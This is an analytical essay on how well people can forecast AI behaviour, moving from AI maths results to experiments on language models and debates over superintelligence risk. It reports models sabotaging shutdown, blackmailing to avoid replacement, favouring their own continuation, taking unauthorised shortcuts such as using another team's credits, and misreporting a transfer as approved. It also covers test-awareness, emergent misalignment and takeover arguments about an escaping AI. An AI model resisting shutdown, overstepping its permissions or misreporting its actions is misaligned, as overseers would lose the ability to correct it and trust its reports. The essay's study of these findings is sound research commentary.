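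Some AI results contain few new ideas for people to learn. The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to the answer Erdős expected. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known tools in an area where people had not thought to apply them. The mathematicians Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Sutherland both commented in the article. Tsimerman said that AIs can explore for longer than people "without getting overwhelmed". Sutherland said that experts may neglect a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so he expects AIs to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. This kind of superiority is mostly patience, and it doesn't prevent people from understanding the results. The Unique Games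 proof shows that AIs can also invent new constructions, but people have been able to learn those too.

### Foreseeing what an AI will prove

Experts have been much worse at predicting these results than at understanding them. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a note Gasarch wrote about two years earlier on two well-known problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For n numbers or n points, the standard methods take roughly n² and n³ steps respectively, and Gasarch recorded the common belief that nobody could reduce either exponent. In October 2026, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model.

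Gasarch had noted that people held the belief mainly because many had tried and failed, which was not mathematical evidence. Some forecasts about superintelligence have the same weakness, because they infer a limit from human failure, and that limit may disappear when something more capable tries. A proved limit, such as Turing's result about the halting problem, applies to any computer program. Some experts did better than the common opinion. Moshkovitz, unlike many of her colleagues, had never doubted that the Unique Games Conjecture was true, though she did not foresee the construction that would prove it.

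Forecasters can't predict which problems a system will solve just from knowing that it is very capable. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Someone who knew that rate in advance could have expected several hundred results but could not have said which problems they would be on. Chess is different because a player only has to be better than the opponent, while a mathematical problem may be too hard for everyone.

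Fortnow's forecasts have failed in the same way. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he hadn't imagined that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that he still believes settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in his field, will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

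### What games and proofs leave untested

In all these cases, people knew what the system was trying to do. They had written the rules of the game or chosen the problem, and the system gained nothing by misleading them. It is also unusually hard to deceive people with a proof, because a checker rejects it if a necessary step is missing. But a plan for running a company or curing a disease can leave out its most important consequence and still look complete. No program like Lean exists to check that such a plan is harmless, because nobody can state in a formal language everything that people would count as harm.

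People also had as much time as they wanted. Moshkovitz could spend weeks on a proof because nothing bad would happen while she was confused. OpenAI's model used about three hours of computing per problem on average, so it can produce proofs far faster than experts can understand them. If a superintelligence proposed actions at that rate, people would have to delay nearly all of them or approve most without understanding why they were supposed to work.

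The games and proofs also had fixed rules, and anyone who studied them could know every rule. A superintelligence's plan might rely on a law of nature that people haven't discovered, just as an air conditioner relies on one that Arbital's eleventh-century man didn't know. People's success at understanding chess, Go and formal proofs is therefore little evidence that they could understand such a plan.

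## What language models show about foreseeing and reading AI behaviour

Nobody specifies a language model's goals, which makes its behaviour harder to predict than that of a Go program or a theorem prover. Many language models now work as agents that write code, handle files and run programs for hours with little supervision. Their behaviour can be used to test forecasts about AIs with unspecified goals, including some forecasts made before these models existed.

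In 2022, three researchers wrote a paper on how AIs built with deep learning might go wrong. They later updated it with examples of real systems misbehaving as they had expected, and Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 404* that many of the forecasts have come true. That is a real success, but one example among many models and a great many tests is enough to confirm a forecast that some AI will at some point misbehave in a certain way. It is much harder to say how often an AI will do so, and why.

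Arbital contains a more specific forecast that many convergent strategies should arise naturally once a goal-directed agent broadly understands its own situation. However, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at general science. These models can discuss instrumental convergence, so experimenters have looked for it in the models' behaviour.

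### Whether models resist being switched off

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed to allow it.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, asked whether this came from a drive to survive or from unclear instructions. They ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each wording, and counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance. With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied 7 per cent of the time. When the instructions said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84 per cent. When they added that allowing shutdown took priority over everything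 else, compliance reached 100 per cent and stayed there even when the model learned that a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied in every run.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that Gemini had received two conflicting orders and that it was unclear which mattered more. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instruction and failed to comply, its written reasoning included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

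A reader objected that instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour. The model tried to stay on because being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. In the reader's view, clear instructions only outweighed that reasoning, and developers can't list every useful but unwanted action in a prompt. One of the investigators replied that such reasoning within a single task is different from a lasting wish to survive. He thought it was manageable if people can set an AI's priorities in plain words. The reader answered that an AI that rediscovered the value of staying on in every new task would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting wish to survive.

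Omohundro derived self-protection from planning alone, so the theory never needed a survival drive. But a forecaster who knew the theory and the model's task would still have needed the exact wording of the instructions to predict whether the model would resist shutdown 7 per cent of the time or 100 per cent. When Palisade made its instructions clearer, the resistance decreased but did not stop.

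### Blackmail, and where it came from

In a test by Anthropic, a model working for a fictional company learned that people planned to shut it down, and had an opportunity to blackmail one of them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed that person in up to 96 per cent of runs. That figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

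In one version of the test, the replacement AI had exactly the same goals and performed better, yet most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail. Under the standard argument for self-preservation, an agent would accept such a successor. Some models distrusted the assurance about the successor, which would fit the argument, but others wrote that self-preservation was critical. The forecast that AIs would resist replacement was correct in this test, but partly for reasons that aren't in the theory.

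Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces the blackmail mainly to pretraining. Later training had failed to correct it because nearly all the safety training used ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools to act with. In a longer account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that models inherit humanlike motives from text, but those motives evidently include the ones people write for fictional machines.

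Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but such a score can be weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

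### One decision judged from two sides

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because its training may have taught it to say no. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent answers instead. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI with one that scored slightly better. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current AI and once as the replacement. They counted a decision as self-preserving if the model favoured keeping the current AI in the first role but replacing it in the second.

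Of the 23 models, 13 reversed themselves between the two roles in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. In the role of the current AI, models often cited switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, then dismissed the same costs in the other role. Reasoning before answering reduced these reversals. One Qwen model reversed itself in 76.6 per cent of cases, while a version trained to reason did so in 33.2 per cent. An explicit instruction to accept replacement lowered these figures to 32.1 and 3.2 per cent.

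The test may partly measure how readily a model plays a role, since a lawyer who argues for whichever client hires her would show the same reversal without caring about either client. Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the scenarios as outsiders. Models playing the replacement usually gave the same verdicts as they did as outsiders, and the distortion came mostly from the role that faced removal. That fits self-preservation better than a tendency to argue equally hard for either role, but it would also fit a model trained on many stories about threatened machines.

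A low score doesn't prove good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced even by models with worse test results. Yang notes in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that models have also protected other models from shutdown, often with no explicit incentive. An account based only on an agent's own survival doesn't explain this behaviour.

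### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used less dramatic settings. Ten models did seven kinds of office computing task, such as keeping a service running on a tight budget. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without permission. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

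In the basic version of the tasks, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The approved procedure can't finish the task | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The prompt calls success critical | 0.0 |
| The prompt also describes the stakes as existential (compared with critical) | −0.5 |
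| The shortcut is permitted but useless (compared with permitted and useful) | −7.6 |

The models' behaviour depended on whether the shortcut was useful and hardly changed in response to dramatic language. This is evidence that they reason instrumentally within a single task. They usually tried the approved procedure first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users.

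Knowing the incentive wasn't enough to predict what a given model would do. When the approved procedure couldn't cover a budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits in one run. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Models took the shortcut in only 37 of the 210 runs where nothing else would work.

### Errors that serve no goal

All these experiments look for an AI that steadily pursues something it shouldn't. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of models' failure is of that kind. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

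error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. If a model picks different options on different attempts, much of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

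This share rose with the length of the model's reasoning on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take longer, which explains part of the pattern. But even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget in advance slightly reduced incoherence in most models, so extra thinking isn't harmful in itself, and unusually long reasoning may just be a sign that the reasoning has become confused.

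In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the variance itself falls. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.03 and 0.07, the larger model has a quarter of the error and about a third of the variance, but its incoherence is 70 per cent instead of 50.

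Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they got better at aiming for the right point faster than they got better at reaching it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, people will often be unable to predict either an AI's actions or their outcome. The passenger on the way to the airport can predict where she will end up without knowing which turns her driver will take, because all his likely routes lead there, but high-variance failures have no common outcome to predict.

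The study's evidence applies less to a superintelligence, which would have to succeed at long and difficult tasks and so must have overcome much of this variance. Averaging ten independent answers, for example, cuts the variance to about a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. The evidence is also limited because the tasks in the study had agreed right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

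### Surprises from training

The best-known surprise is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a lesson.

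Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible results, which included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Yet *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Some of the information needed for a forecast therefore existed before the training, but nobody had known to look for it.

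Extrapolating from a trend can also produce a wrong forecast. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 prompts to a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. Another AI judged whether each answer contained reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, such as an argument for evading shutdown. The share of such answers was 25.0 per cent at the first stage, 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning and 11.8 per cent at the end. Someone extrapolating from the early rise would have predicted a further increase. The exact height of the peak is doubtful because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at that stage, but the later fall is clear.

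Behaviour also does not reliably carry over from one version of a model to the next. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 reversed itself in 20.3 per cent of scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 61.3 per cent.

Testing a model before release can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when staff used it. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. That worked because the failures happened inside the company, where people could stop the model and try again.

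### What statistics can forecast

Some properties of language models are much easier to forecast than their motives. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As Hägele and colleagues note, loss broadly follows a power law in the number N of parameters, the adjustable values in the network:

loss ∝ N^(−α)

If α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have a loss about a fifth lower. OpenAI used a similar law, relating loss to computing power, to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But researchers can't tell from a model's loss which new abilities it will have, or what it will do with them.

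Features of a task can help predict whether a model will succeed at it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that models succeed less often on tasks that take skilled people longer. METR estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Like the success rate on open mathematical problems, these results allow a fair forecast for a large batch of tasks but not for any one of them.

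Rare behaviour needs a different method, because a test may be too small to catch it. If a behaviour never occurs in n independent runs, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Gemini's 1,000 perfect runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) used small samples of test questions to predict rare bad responses in much larger ones. They estimated each question's probability of producing a bad response, even when that probability was low. The highest probability rose in a regular way as they added questions, so they could estimate how high it would be among up to a thousand times as many. The method assumes that later questions will be of the same kind as the tested ones, but a superintelligence's first real opportunity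 to take control would be different in kind from its tests.

### Whether anyone can read a model's reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a way round these limits. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini's reasoning and suspected that the model was confused about its instructions. They then changed the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed, and this test is what makes their explanation convincing.

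The account a model gives its user afterwards is less reliable. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, a Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". A supervisor who relied on that report would have wrongly believed that the transfer was approved, though this doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive.

Supervision may also get harder as models change. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

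Interpretability researchers study the network's internal activity instead. If they could read an AI's goals there, they wouldn't have to infer them from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved is not enough to determine them. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* he explains why it now concentrates on problems where it can test whether its methods help. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity linked to this recognition and suppressed it, and the model then behaved somewhat worse in some tests. They could not have learned from the model's actions alone that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

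A monitor that could read a model's internal activity might warn people about a plan shortly before the model acted on it. The warning would be useful, but it would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build the model. People would also have to check the monitor's readings against something else, such as what the model does next, but they couldn't wait for the model to act if the plan was one that would work only once.

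### From these models to a superintelligence

A single counterexample from a current model can refute a sweeping claim. Gemini can plan well enough to notice that a shutdown will stop its task, and still accept the shutdown when its instructions are clear. So the ability to plan doesn't by itself make an AI resist. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail although Anthropic had not meant to teach it to, so developers' intentions alone don't determine how a model behaves either.

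It is much harder to infer a superintelligence's rate of misconduct from the rate in these models. None of the experiments gave a model a real chance to gain great power, the situation in which Tarsney's theorems make their strongest prediction. One would expect a low rate of misconduct in office work whether a model's motives were harmless or it merely had little to gain. Greater ability could also raise or lower the rate. A superintelligence would less often find that the approved procedure couldn't finish the job, the condition that most increased shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests. But it would also find shortcuts that nobody had thought to forbid.

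## Whether unpredictability weakens or strengthens forecasts of catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would act, yet are confident that it would kill everyone. In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they reconcile the two claims by distinguishing hard calls from easy calls. Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their main examples. You almost certainly won't win tomorrow's lottery, though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. They write that "all that uncertainty adds up to a very strong prediction".

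Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a forecast of catastrophe, even if most possible outcomes are bad. The forecaster also needs to know roughly how likely each outcome is. If you pick six numbers out of 59 in a lottery, you can safely predict that you won't match all six, because the machine is equally likely to draw any of about 45 million combinations. If somebody had rigged the machine in your favour, you still couldn't predict how the balls would bounce, but your forecast would be wrong. AI developers are trying to make good outcomes more likely, much as someone rigging the draw would, and much of the argument about the book is over whether they can.

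### Which premise carries the confidence

The book's argument assumes that someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. It then goes roughly as follows:

1. The superintelligence will be able to get what it wants, even if all of humanity opposes it.
2. It will want something that its makers did not intend.
3. Almost nothing it might want is best achieved by keeping people alive.
4. So everyone will die.

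The comparison with Stockfish supports only the first premise. Instrumental convergence gives some support to the third, since people use resources and might interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a future full of flourishing people to a house with a prime number of stones, which nobody would build by accident.

To illustrate the second and third premises, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to keep its users talking. As the blogger Scott Alexander describes the example in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a superintelligent Mink that had learned exactly that goal would cage people and make them chat all day. With one small complication in the goal, it would prefer artificial conversation partners and kill the real ones. With another, it would spend eternity receiving strange strings of text that score higher on its measure of engagement than any conversation. It is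 hard to predict which of these Mink would want, but all of them end badly for people.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose these complications, however. A different one might leave Mink wanting to talk to people who are free and healthy, and the example doesn't show how likely that is. Most of the book's confidence therefore depends on a strong version of the second premise, in which the AI's goals differ from the intended ones and also include too little concern for people to keep them alive. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

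Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the chance of extinction at around 95 to 99 per cent, while his own figure is below 25 per cent. One common objection to such high numbers is that many things have to go wrong. If a catastrophe needed five things to happen, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, its probability would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, each step would have to be about 99 per cent likely. But if survival required developers to solve alignment, notice their mistakes and restrain every reckless competitor, the same method would make survival look unlikely, and both calculations are only as reliable as the evidence for each step.

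### Whether complexity would defeat the AI too

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Timothy B. Lee uses the book's claims about unpredictability against its first premise. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody could have predicted the specific results of evolution, such as the peacock's tail, "no matter how clever you are". Yet their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out how DNA works, and could then design new forms of life. Lee thinks living things, wars and elections are too complex for any mind to understand fully or control, so the AI would have to rely on slow experiments that often fail.

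In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) reports the book's answer. The AI would run simulations, learn far more from existing data than people have, and design things with enough margin to work despite its remaining uncertainty. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make inventions like microscopic self-replicating factories easy.

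Lee's objection is strong against a timetable of one week but weaker against the AI's eventual success, because the AI could achieve a result without foreseeing every step. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing that DNA existed. The complexity of war also hinders both sides, so it doesn't especially protect the less intelligent one.

Lee also points out that a person can avoid a humiliating loss to a chess program such as Stockfish by running a second copy and playing its moves. People could likewise ask other AIs for advice, so he thinks the outcome depends on whether the best AI would be dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep the other AIs on our side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another instead. A second copy of Stockfish is a reliable adviser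 because it tries to win for whichever side it is playing. Lee's challenge to the premise about power therefore depends on people being able to give at least some AIs the right goals.

### Whether there would be only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of their book in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier objects that this argument depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI passes from below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes. She finds only two sentences on the idea in the book's introduction, and no defence of it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, because if AI improves gradually, people can learn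 from weaker systems that fail in similar ways.

Alexander has the same complaint about the story in the middle of the book. An AI called Sable becomes much smarter when its makers use a new technique called parallel scaling, and it soon escapes. Alexander thinks the invented technique turns a gradual danger into a sudden one. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have defended it if they consider it likely. Kraus adds that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation.

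Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI people can safely test is always in a different situation from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Even if AI improved smoothly, there would be a first system able to defeat humanity, and no earlier test would have given a system the chance to do so.

But gradual progress could make the earlier tests more informative. If a crew adds a tonne of cargo to a ship every day, the ship will sink on one particular day, but the crew can watch the waterline rise. It is unclear whether AI has a similar visible sign that changes in step with the danger. Evidence from language models offers little reassurance so far, since their behaviour in tests of self-preservation has sometimes changed sharply from one version to the next.

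Collier's broadest criticism is that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that engineers would design AIs by hand, and he expected an AI's values to change drastically as it improved itself. Developers now train neural networks instead, and the book presents this as a reason to expect strange values. A defender could reply that both methods fail because so few goals are safe. If so, the details of modern training add little to the case, and it is harder to say what evidence would have counted against it.

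### The demand for successful predictions

Richard Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky on this in a written debate in 2021. They began with Yudkowsky's earlier emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and then uses its new intelligence to do so again. Deep learning had since produced powerful systems without it. Yudkowsky said that his argument had not been false, but that something else had happened first. Ngo answered that a forecast based on such an argument also assumes that nothing else will intervene, and that Yudkowsky's claims about goal-directed AI might depend on the same assumption.

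Ngo then asked what expected utility theory, on which those claims rely, had correctly predicted in advance. He expected a deep theory to make some surprising predictions, and warned that people easily overrate a theory that fits facts they already know. Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts everyday facts: people want some things more than others, and someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them making it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He argued that this is evidence for the theory even though everyone already knew it, because organisms might instead have enjoyed rolling down hills. He also pointed out that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings.

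As Yudkowsky said, known facts can support a theory. The facts he gave support the claim that capable agents pursue goals, which few of the book's reviewers dispute, but they don't show which goals training will produce. He also made one prediction about AI, that a large network trained until it solved many novel problems would tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood when dividing its resources between plans. Later experiments give this prediction limited support. In tests with office tasks, language models took forbidden shortcuts more often when the shortcuts were useful, though they usually didn't take them.

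Yudkowsky also said that if this were a question of thermodynamics, he would rule out success as he would a perpetual motion machine. Because he had no theory as well tested as thermodynamics, he preferred to say "it sure looks like X" and watch for a miracle. This is more modest than the comparison with melting ice made four years later, although he put the chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10 per cent. He complained, with some justification, that Ngo had not asked for the same record of predictions to support Paul Christiano's essay arguing for a slower takeoff.

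### Forecasts of when and forecasts of what

During the same debate, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. He later softened this to a very tentative guess. Companies have since run paid driverless taxis in several American cities, so the guess was wrong. But it was mainly a guess about timing, so its failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

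Forecasts of when AI will be developed have a poor record. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) analysed 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave dates. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. Over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues think the record is poor partly because forecasters get almost no feedback, without which expert judgement tends to be bad in any field.

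Expertise was also a poor guide to which forecasts to trust. In 1955, leading computer scientists proposed a two-month summer workshop at Dartmouth College where ten people would work on language, abstraction and self-improvement in machines. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly warned that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, especially with ambiguous language. But he also wrongly suggested that digital computers might be near their limit.

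Ray Kurzweil did better by extending trends in computing. Nine volunteers assessed the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's own review, which counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

Some more recent forecasts have been much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey answers with results. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual best was 40.7 per cent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 article on recent forecasts is titled *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated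 it*.

The timing of some advances is especially hard to predict because they need a new idea as well as steady work. Armstrong and colleagues gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. They wrote that if building a human-level AI were as hard, forecasts of its date would need much wider margins of error.

Alexander describes sceptics who add up possible delays until a catastrophe looks a century away. Recent progress weakens this argument for ignoring the danger, because AI has improved about as fast as forecasters expected, or faster. But if forecasters underestimate how fast AI will improve, that does not mean they are wrong about what goals it will have.

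Armstrong and colleagues' most relevant case study for forecasts of what AI will do is Omohundro's paper on AI drives. They separate the claim that an AI could develop dangerous drives from the claim that it very likely would. They consider the first nearly certain, but the second needs further assumptions, since many intelligent humans don't seek power or try to improve themselves. They also count the flaws found in all of the critics' proposals for easily avoiding the danger as evidence for the theory. This evidence is weak, because people can fail to find a solution even if the danger is unlikely. The book's claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity is likewise much less likely to be wrong than its claim that one would.

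Even a correct forecast of what will happen may not tell people how to respond. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, commissioned research into the objection that nobody could know what to do about AI decades ahead. *Can we know what to do about AI?* lists the historical cases chosen for study, including Svante Arrhenius's 1896 prediction that human activity would warm the climate, Leo Szilard's efforts in the 1930s to keep his atomic bomb patent secret from Germany, and China's one-child policy. A reader objected that many of these cases are famous because the forecasters were right or had a large effect, so the proportion of successes would mean almost nothing. The cases can still show why a correct forecast may not lead to action. Arrhenius was right about the warming but expected it to take thousands of years, so his forecast gave his contemporaries little reason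 to act.

### What follows if nobody can predict

A warning of extinction can't rest on complete ignorance of what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom argued in 1998 that if its behaviour were totally unpredictable, people would have no reason to try to make things turn out well. They would also have no reason to ban it, because they couldn't say that building a superintelligence would turn out worse than not building one.

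Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from partial ignorance. They put the burden of proof on the builders, so they think an insoluble prediction problem would be a decisive reason not to deploy a superintelligence. On their view, a system that later turned out to be harmless would still have been unsafe to deploy, because nobody knew it was harmless. Yampolskiy concludes from unpredictability that completely safe AI will never be possible. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), argues that people should build AI tools but not systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, which he thinks they could not reliably control.

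Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to give a probability of catastrophe, because the behaviour of systems smarter than us lies "behind an epistemic event horizon". But they also say that their argument is a reason to think catastrophe more likely, since it implies that present work on alignment has little effect. One can judge catastrophe more likely without giving a number, but doing so requires some idea of what an unaligned superintelligence would do, which they doubt anyone can predict.

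Their case for caution doesn't depend on that claim. A regulator can refuse a new drug without proving that it kills, if the possible harm is serious and patients can manage without it. The argument is persuasive for superintelligence to the extent that both conditions hold, and someone who expected AI to cure most diseases might dispute the second. Caution also requires forecasts. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a ban would have to separate research that might lead to a superintelligence from harmless research, and they doubt anyone will find a straightforward way to do it.

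Alexander explains that people are reluctant to act on possibilities they can't rule out because they hear many warnings, such as those about falling sperm counts or dying insects, and responding to all of them with drastic measures would be disastrous. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. But in early 2020 many people dismissed the danger of a Covid pandemic as speculative, and it caught them unprepared. Alexander knows of no simple rule for telling such cases apart. He thinks AI deserves more concern than most, partly because people might not be able to respond after a superintelligence had gone wrong.

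Quirk thinks it hardly matters whether the chance of extinction is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, because any of these is too high to justify building a superintelligence. That is a reasonable argument against building one now, but what people should do instead still depends on the details of the forecast. Collier argues that MIRI's proposed limits on computer chips follow from its belief that a single AI will improve too fast for anyone to monitor or oppose. If several AIs improve gradually over years, monitoring them and learning from their failures becomes a more promising plan.
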